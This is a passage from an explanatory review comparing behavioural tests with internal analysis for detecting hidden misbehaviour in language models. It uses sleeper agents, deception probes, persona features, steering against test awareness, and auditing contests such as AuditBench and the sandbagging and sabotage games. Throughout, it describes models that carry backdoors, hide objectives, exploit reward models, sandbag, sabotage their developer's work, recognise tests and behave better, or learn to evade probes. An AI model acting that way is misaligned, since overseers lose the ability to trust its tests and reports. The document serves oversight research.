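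### A planted behaviour that was easy to read

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) raised hopes that a probe might not need such examples. The researchers studied the models from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which misbehave in response to a trigger such as the year 2024. They built their probe from short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Although these exchanges did not mention the trigger, the probe detected almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave.

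The researchers acknowledged that the planted behaviour may have been unusually easy to read. Training had given these models two sharply different modes and many examples of each. A coding agent that has picked up a habit of skipping approvals may have no separate mode for it, and its internal states might look the same as when it takes any other shortcut.

### Probes for lying

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The models answered 1,000 factual questions, with one system prompt for honest answers and another for false ones. On held-out answers of the same kind, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then told the models to answer in the style of a pirate, a robot or a poet, among others. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, about the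 same as guessing.

Kumar then added examples in four styles to the training data, and the probe's AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the failure. However, the successful probe read layer 34 of the model, while the failed one had read layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added examples already scored 0.921 on the four test styles, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Both layers gave near-perfect results on the original data, so an engineer with only that data would have had no reason to prefer layer 34.

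Probes for one kind of lie also worked badly on other kinds. Kumar applied the 27-billion-parameter model's probe for false factual answers to cases where the model contradicts its own apparent belief, and the AUROC was 0.147. The probe generally scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies, as if Δ had turned by more than 90 degrees. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.853, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples.

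The near-perfect scores may not measure how well the probe detects lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly false answers, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probe flagged these just as reliably as the real lies, so it seems to detect that someone has told the model to lie. The coding agent would have no such instruction if it invented an approval, so the probe might miss it.

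*Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer in a much smaller model, where a probe trained on lies about geography also caught lies about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and changing the subject is a weak test when the lies share a template, which the paper acknowledges the probe may have learned.

Models can also learn to evade probes. Kumar cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which training rewarded a model for low probe scores. The scores fell to the level of guessing, but the model kept producing deceptive answers.

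### From short prompts to very long ones

An agent's session is much longer than the examples researchers usually train probes on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this shift to longer inputs at Google DeepMind. Their probes are meant to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks rather than misbehaviour by the model itself, but the problem of length is the same.

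The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. The long prompts could contain around 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. This probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

A probe can avoid this by using the highest score from any short stretch of the text. But a longer text has more stretches that could score high by chance, so the probe may raise too many false alarms.

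| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighting within windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
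| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The version with windows did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The researchers recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model.

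This result is more encouraging than Kumar's because the researchers found out why the probe failed and designed one that didn't. But they had labelled examples of every kind of attack to test it on. A company that wants to detect unapproved releases could hide a known example in a long session to check whether its probe works there, although it could not test for a change it had not thought of.

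### Features and the hope of a "test set for safety"

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to avoid choosing examples, because they catalogue a model's concepts before anyone decides what to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers found features for lying, seeking power and treacherous turns.

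The researchers hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in deployment. They also warned against reading much into the existence of features for behaviours such as lying, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without doing so. For example, a feature for treacherous turns might activate only because the input is a passage by Bostrom about them.

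The catalogue was also incomplete, because the features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Later tests found features that failed when the input changed in simple ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a feature that seemed to stand for "living room" and translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Templeton and colleagues did find multilingual features, but an engineer can't assume that a given feature is multilingual.

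*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports mixed results. The researchers looked for features that track whether a question is answerable, then tested them on new sets of questions. A few did well on questions about celebrities, where an ordinary linear probe did badly, but the researchers could identify those features only by testing them on the new questions.

New combinations of familiar concepts may pose a more basic problem. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the concepts in the missing combination, even when the researchers supplied the correct concepts during training. Linear probes can fail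 in the same situation. An older method, sparse coding, succeeded. It runs a new search for each input to find the few concepts that best explain it, which takes more computation.

The stuck release could be such a combination. The agent may have worked on urgent releases and waited for missing approvals while a colleague was online, but never faced an urgent release with a missing approval and nobody to ask.

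### Forecasting misbehaviour during training

The best evidence that internals can give early warning comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more broadly. For instance, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track such changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure turns the description into prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Chen and colleagues found that when training moved a model along such a vector, it tended to show more of the trait.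 They could use the vectors to flag problematic training data in advance. They also found that adding the vector during training could prevent the change, because the model itself then needed to shift less in that direction.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a different route at OpenAI, starting from features instead of a chosen trait:

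1. They trained copies of GPT-4o on thousands of bad answers about health, law, cars and other subjects, and measured misalignment with 44 prompts.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which ones had become more active after training.
3. They steered the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
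4. They read the texts to which these ten responded most.

The strongest feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the misaligned copies behave better. The feature's average increase in activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

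Wang and colleagues tested whether the feature gives early warning by mixing good and bad answers in different proportions. The feature became clearly more active when 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. In the mixtures they tried, misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health and 75% for code.

This is not clearly a successful forecast. The feature correctly indicated what more of the same data would do. But a developer who stopped training at 5% would have been warned about a model that did not misbehave in any test. That model might never misbehave, or might do so too rarely for 44 prompts to reveal it, even with repeated sampling.

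A second case is more convincing. The researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it too scored 0% on the 44 prompts of the main test. But the toxic persona feature, which had been found with a different kind of misbehaviour, was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

Wang and colleagues stress that their task was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

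### How well the early warnings hold up

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The paper traced the features to web pages about villains and domination.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned the idea into a monitor. They computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from the model before its additional training. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

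change in trait t = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · d_t

where d_t is the direction for that trait. A standard learning algorithm then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The researchers fitted it on four training sets, tested it on three others, and called a model dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

Across 468 snapshots of four models, the monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the other 251 (2.0%). It raised the alarm before the behavioural test or at the same snapshot in 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous. Because that figure includes ties, it does not measure how much warning a developer would get. Still, running 115 prompts without grading any answers takes much less work than a behavioural test at every snapshot.

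Harmless training can also change a model's activations a lot. In two runs with Llama, the activations had moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the pattern across all seven traits distinguished the two runs. Nghiem and colleagues also expect that a developer may have to recalibrate the monitor for a different model or training method, which requires new behavioural tests.

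Other internal signs have proved less reliable. Earlier researchers reported that a model's added weights suddenly changed direction when it became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw the sudden change in the first round but not in the later two, and it did not consistently track misbehaviour.

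Rao and colleagues also found that 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's behaviour at once. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and the rapid improvement largely disappeared when the lengths were made similar. They tested only one model and did not examine persona features, so their results do not contradict Wang and colleagues' main finding. The results show, however, that a signal seen once during training may not appear the next time the model changes in the same way.

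All of these forecasts concern models that have just had short, narrow training, and most of the misbehaviour is bad answers to single questions. None of the studies predicts what an agent will do late in a working session.

### Steering a model away from recognising a test

Internal analysis can also support a behavioural test rather than replace it. Testers can change the model's activations so that it treats the test as real use, instead of making the environment more realistic. They then count how often the model misbehaves.

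The need for this has become more pressing. According to Heidari and colleagues, a 2026 Anthropic system card reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator did not consider the results reliable.

The testers compute a direction of length one, v̂, from paired prompts about real use and tests, as Heidari and colleagues did with their 16 pairs. They multiply it by m, the average length of the model's activations at that layer. While the model runs, they replace each activation a with

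a + α · m · v̂

The strength α is usually between −1 and 1. With α = 0.2, the testers add a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation. A positive α pushes the model towards real use and a negative one towards a test.

The 16 pairs come from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it believed it was being tested, so that they would know how it behaved in deployment. Steering the model towards real use made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had computed the steering direction before training the model to behave differently, so the direction could not have reflected the trained habit.

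A developer that trusts an earlier version of its model is in a similar position. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had trained the model to associate them with tests. A model that hides sabotage might not rely on the same direction, or on any single direction.

Anthropic tried the approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and described the results in the model's system card (2025). Suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested increased misbehaviour in some tests, though generally not above the level of earlier Claude models. Unlike Hua and colleagues, Anthropic did not know the right answer in advance, so it had to decide what an increase meant.

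### What the probe for test recognition measures

Heidari and colleagues partly checked the direction itself. Their probes could separate tests from real use, but the probe scores barely correlated with what the models said about being tested. Random directions gave peak correlations of a similar size, and higher ones in four of the six models. The real probe's largest correlation was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions reached 0.134.

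The weak correlation is only limited evidence against the method, because the data varied so little. All the prompts in this comparison came from one honesty benchmark, so every one was a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers (99.83% for one model) contained no sign of test awareness. Even a good measure of whether a model recognises a test could therefore correlate weakly with the model's remarks about being tested. The result does show that testers can't use such remarks to confirm that a probe measures test recognition.

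The steering results are also of limited relevance to testers. Steering the models towards the test side made them talk more about being tested, but testers need to steer the other way. Doing so did not consistently reduce such remarks, because the models made hardly any to begin with. The experiment therefore does not show that steering can remove a model's recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues measured only what the models said, so their results do not show whether steering would have changed any misbehaviour.

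The results give some support for reusing an old direction. In the two Olmo models, the directions from successive stages of assistant training were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The direction from before assistant training was less similar (0.72 and 0.83). A direction from an earlier version may therefore remain usable through later training of the same kind, but a developer should check this after any larger change.

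The choice of layer and token matters here too. In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the probe on the last token worked only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, it also worked in the middle layers. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova's (2026) warning that such probes may respond to a prompt's format instead of to whether it is a test. They consider this unlikely for their direction because the 16 pairs match in style and length.

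### Removed pretence or a damaged model

Suppose the coding agent skips the approval step in 1% of mock releases, but in 6% when the company steers it towards real use. The agent may have behaved well without steering because it recognised the test. But steering also disturbs other computations, so the agent may instead have lost track of the approval rule. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Weaker steering could cause damage that is harder to notice.

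The company can tell the two explanations apart only with further measurements. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation would predict.

| Measurement | If the agent was pretending | If steering damages the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skips approval in the mock release, no steering | 1% | 1% |
| The same, steered towards real use | 6% | 6% |
| The same, steered equally hard in random directions | 1% | 5% |
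| Fails routine tasks when steered towards real use (5% without steering) | 5% | 15% |
| Skips approval in real sessions, no steering | 6% | 1% |
| Skips approval in copies of those sessions, steered towards real use | 6% | 6% |

One random direction is not enough, since it might happen to be harmless. If the company tries 19, and the real direction is no different from them, it has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the most skipped approvals. Even this comparison may be too lenient. A model probably makes little use of most random directions, so pushing along them may disturb it less than pushing along a meaningful one. A fairer control would be a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal requests, computed from pairs of prompts in the same way.

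The last two rows test the explanation more directly. If the direction only removes the agent's recognition of a test, it should make little difference in sessions that the agent already takes to be real. But the company would need recordings of real sessions in which a release got stuck, and it may have few or none.

An agent could also pass all these checks without having pretended. Vetter and colleagues made aligned models misbehave by steering a single feature. The steering created the misbehaviour, so it isn't evidence that the models had been hiding a bad character during their tests. Steering an agent along a direction from "AI evaluator" to "real user" might also create misbehaviour if that direction also represents the idea that nobody is checking the work. A deployed agent may know that its owner keeps logs, in which case the steered agent would misbehave more often than the deployed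 one.

If steering causes no additional misbehaviour, the agent may be honest, or it may still recognise the test despite the steering. The company could check by asking the steered agent to tell mock sessions from real ones. If it still can, the steering has not worked, and the clean result is no stronger evidence than a clean result from an ordinary test. If it can't, steering may only have made the agent worse at answering questions. The company has to rule this out, for example by asking the agent to sort the same sessions by programming language.

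## Behavioural and internal methods compared on models with planted behaviours

To compare the methods fairly, researchers need models whose misbehaviour they know in advance. If one team tests the company's coding agent in a replica and finds nothing wrong, while another studies its activations and reports a habit of inventing approvals, nobody can say which team is right, because nobody yet knows what the agent will do after release. Researchers therefore train a model, called a model organism, to have a particular hidden behaviour. They then give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often each method finds it.

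The sleeper agents that Anthropic detected with simple probes were also model organisms, but the people who built the probes knew what they were looking for. In a blind contest, the investigators have to form the right hypothesis themselves.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an influential contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The flaws included giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film or use needless decimal places. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

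Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with an open model. Like Marks and colleagues, they left five flaws out of the second stage, so the model had only read about them. It exploited them anyway, which suggests it had learned to aim for high scores in general.

Three of the four human teams in the original contest found the model's objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques used in the contest. This is a success for internal analysis, since the teams did not know the objective beforehand and the model had learned to hide it.

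However, the autoencoder had been trained on the model's own data, including the documents about the flaws, so the internal method had indirect access to the training data. The replication used a ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. Among the 20 most active features, the researchers found one that responded both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents. In the original model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the objective, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

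An investigator can also find the flaws by searching the training data, which may include a document that describes them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the same game with chat, internal tools and a search tool for the training data. It won 13% of the time, and 42% when another program pooled the findings of many investigators. Anthropic calls both the internal tools and the data search key to winning, so the win rates don't measure what internal analysis would achieve alone. The rates may also be too high because Anthropic had developed the investigator on this game.

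The developer of the coding agent could also search the agent's training data. But if the agent learned from many graded tasks to skip approvals, there may be no document that describes the habit.

Methods that use only the model's text did less well in this game, and their performance depended on the concealment training. In one such method, the model continues a passage that discusses the assistant in the third person. With this method, 11.4% of samples from the original model revealed something about the flaws, compared with almost none from the replication.

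### AuditBench

Testing a single model can't show which method works better in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on demonstrations of it or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder one teaches a model to give replies with the confession removed, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. These combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

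The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. In each experiment it also received one other tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

The white-box tools read or changed activations. They included sparse autoencoders, steering, and the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The black-box tools used only the target's text. With these, the agent could write the beginning of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue without chat formatting. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results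 at once.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

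The best black-box tool leads because of its results on the models trained on documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment training. All four groups of models are the same size, so its success rate on the models trained on demonstrations must have averaged only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will probably produce similar documents when it continues raw text. The tool may therefore have worked partly by recovering the training data, much as the search tool did in the earlier game.

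The effect of the white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Effect of adding a white-box tool, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none (less than one percentage point) |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
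| Demonstrations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A good deal of the gain in the first row comes from one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Even if the other three white-box tools had made no difference on this model, it would account for about a quarter of the 6.7-point rise. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, all of which had the milder concealment training. This might help to explain why the white-box tools did worse on the other models.

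In the last group, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat alone. If the coding agent's hidden habits are like those of the hardest models, AuditBench's results give the company little reason to expect either approach to find them.

### The tool-to-agent gap

An investigator can miss the right information even when a tool reveals it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found it with both kinds of tool and give three reasons for it.

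The agent often made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, it never tried it. When it could choose how a reply should begin, it often picked words the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions did better largely because they did this work for the agent.

Misleading results also led the agent away from approaches that would have worked. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those confessions. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target directly only about a third as often, and many of its questions were about dangers that Petri looks for by default, such as self-preservation.

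Even with good evidence, the agent sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was writing answers to match the tests. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

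So the low scores of white-box tools partly reflect how well Claude Haiku 4.5 can interpret their output. A stronger investigator might learn more from the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But a company's own engineers could also misread a feature.

### How the choice of model organism affects the result

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examine how closely models with planted behaviours resemble the models they stand in for. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then tried to identify the bias in each of 163 versions.

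During training, the models gave only the chosen answer and were not taught to explain it. When the researchers later asked for step-by-step reasoning, some models openly used the patient's sex, age or race. The black-box audit was more successful on models that did this more often (rank correlation 0.79), as expected, because an auditor can read a bias that the model states.

The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, so some of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases rather than between models with the same bias. Still, the correlation shows how the choice of model organism can determine which method does better. Behavioural methods have an advantage on models whose outputs openly explain their behaviour, and a researcher who wants internal methods to look useful can train models whose outputs explain nothing.

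Szablewski and colleagues found a similar problem with internal methods. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had included it in the examples used for the model's original assistant training. Researchers usually add a quirk to a finished model through brief specialised training, which often makes the quirk easier for these methods to detect.

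The oracles' average fell to 16.3% on new models trained on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, even though the new models displayed the quirks about as often as the original models. A coding agent that learned to skip approvals during its main training may resemble these harder cases more than it resembles the usual model organism.

The internal methods in this study also worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original. A developer cannot make that comparison for a behaviour that developed during the main training, because they have no otherwise identical model without it.

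Careless training can also make internal methods look worse. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of these quirky models with the logit lens, a simple tool that lists the words a model's activations make most likely partway through its computation. The tool recovered the quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A poor result may therefore mean that the tool is bad or that training has damaged the model.

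Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism has kept its knowledge, conversational ability and normal style of reasoning. These checks make model organisms more useful for comparing detection methods, but a model can pass them and still differ from a naturally misaligned one in the most important way. AuditBench's models resist direct questions, but their developers did not train them to look for signs of a test and behave well when they find them. Nobody knows whether a model that behaves this way would be harder to detect from its text, its internals or both.

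### Contests that include innocent models

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigating agent knows there is something to find. A company investigating its own agent doesn't know whether there is. A method that flagged every agent would catch all the ones with hidden behaviours but would be of no use to the company.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. One team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the others did not sandbag. A second team had to tell them apart without knowing the password.

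The second team failed to do so reliably. Some of the guilty models had learned to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, so their answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes for deception gave better evidence than the text did, but they also raised false alarms on models to which the first team had given harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators also struggled to decide how far to trust the probes when other evidence contradicted them.

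Further training worked best. Training on a single correctly answered test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The method also requires knowing the right answer, and it may work less well on models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

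Behavioural testing did much better in a contest at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. These models mostly behaved normally elsewhere. The researchers added two versions not trained to sabotage and ran Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human auditor with two hours to judge the models classified all five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

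This contest is the closest of these to a replica test, because the sabotage was tied to a particular workplace and the auditor looked for it in simulations of such work. Petri's overall reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the system averaged those transcripts' scores with thousands of others. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A company that looks only at average results from its replica could miss such an agent.

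The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their intentions or to recognise tests. In one transcript, a saboteur wrote that an improper request might be a test and then refused it. But it had already written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. A model that left this out would have produced a transcript with no sign of the goal. The sabotage also spread to some coding work outside Anthropic, which made it easier to find.

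### Predicting decisions instead of naming a trait

An investigator can identify a trait without being able to predict when it will affect behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing such predictions in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, then tested how well an AI predictor could forecast those decisions.

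In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The input has ten fields, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and the model's decision follows a rule that uses one to four of them. The predictor saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. It could also receive the output of one internal tool, or the model's explanation of its decisions. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain the true rule, a third to explain a false one, and a third to give no explanation.

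| Correct forecasts, by what the predictor received besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

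When the explanation was true, reading it worked better than any internal tool. Otherwise, the best internal method was relevance patching, a refinement of gradients that estimates how much each field affects the decision. Most of the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that they mainly showed which fields were in the input, while the gradient methods showed which ones the model used. A feature can therefore correctly indicate that logging is off without showing whether that affects the model's decision.

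The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the predictor had seen only three decisions, and it shrank with more examples. A program with no access to the model's internals took a vote among simple decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, close to what relevance patching scored when the explanations were false. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as looking inside the model, but nobody has that knowledge about a real agent.

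Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let Y be the model's next decision, X the new input, D the decisions already observed, V any explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y when D, V and X are already known. If W doesn't reduce that uncertainty, the gain is zero.

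The same reasoning applies to replica tests. If D contains enough sessions from an exact replica to establish how often the agent takes each action, the internal tool cannot improve a forecast of those rates. Internal analysis can improve the forecast only where the replica is inexact or there are too few sessions. *Pando* tests the second case, because its new inputs come from the same source as the ten examples. It does not test whether internal tools can predict behaviour in a new kind of environment, which the bracket experiment did test for very small models.

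### What a direct contest would require

None of these contests compares replica tests with internal analysis for predicting what an agent will do in a new environment. A contest that did could start with agents whose planted behaviour depends on their surroundings. For example, some might skip a required step only when no colleague is online, others only when they see no sign of a test, and others never. The organisers would need to plant the behaviour with several training methods, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

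Three teams would receive a description of the workplace and some recorded sessions. The first could also build a replica of the workplace. The second would get the agents' activations and weights but could not stage new situations. The third could use both methods. All three would have the same budget and no access to the training data. Before the agents start work, each team would register how often it expects each agent to skip the step in a list of situations, some of them unlike anything in the recordings.

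The organisers would then let the agents work, and would score the forecasts with the same loss that OpenAI used for its replayed conversations. The planted behaviour can be harmless, like the type hints in the steering experiment, so the agents could do real work for real users. If they didn't, the "deployment" would be another replica, and the team that built a replica would have an unfair advantage.

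Such a contest would need about 80 agents per method to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, a method that classifies 80% of agents correctly from one that classifies 60% correctly. It would need fewer if both methods examined the same agents. AuditBench already has 56 models, but they are chat models with fixed traits. Anthropic's sabotage contest includes agents, innocent models and a behaviour tied to a workplace, but it has only five models and no team working from activations.
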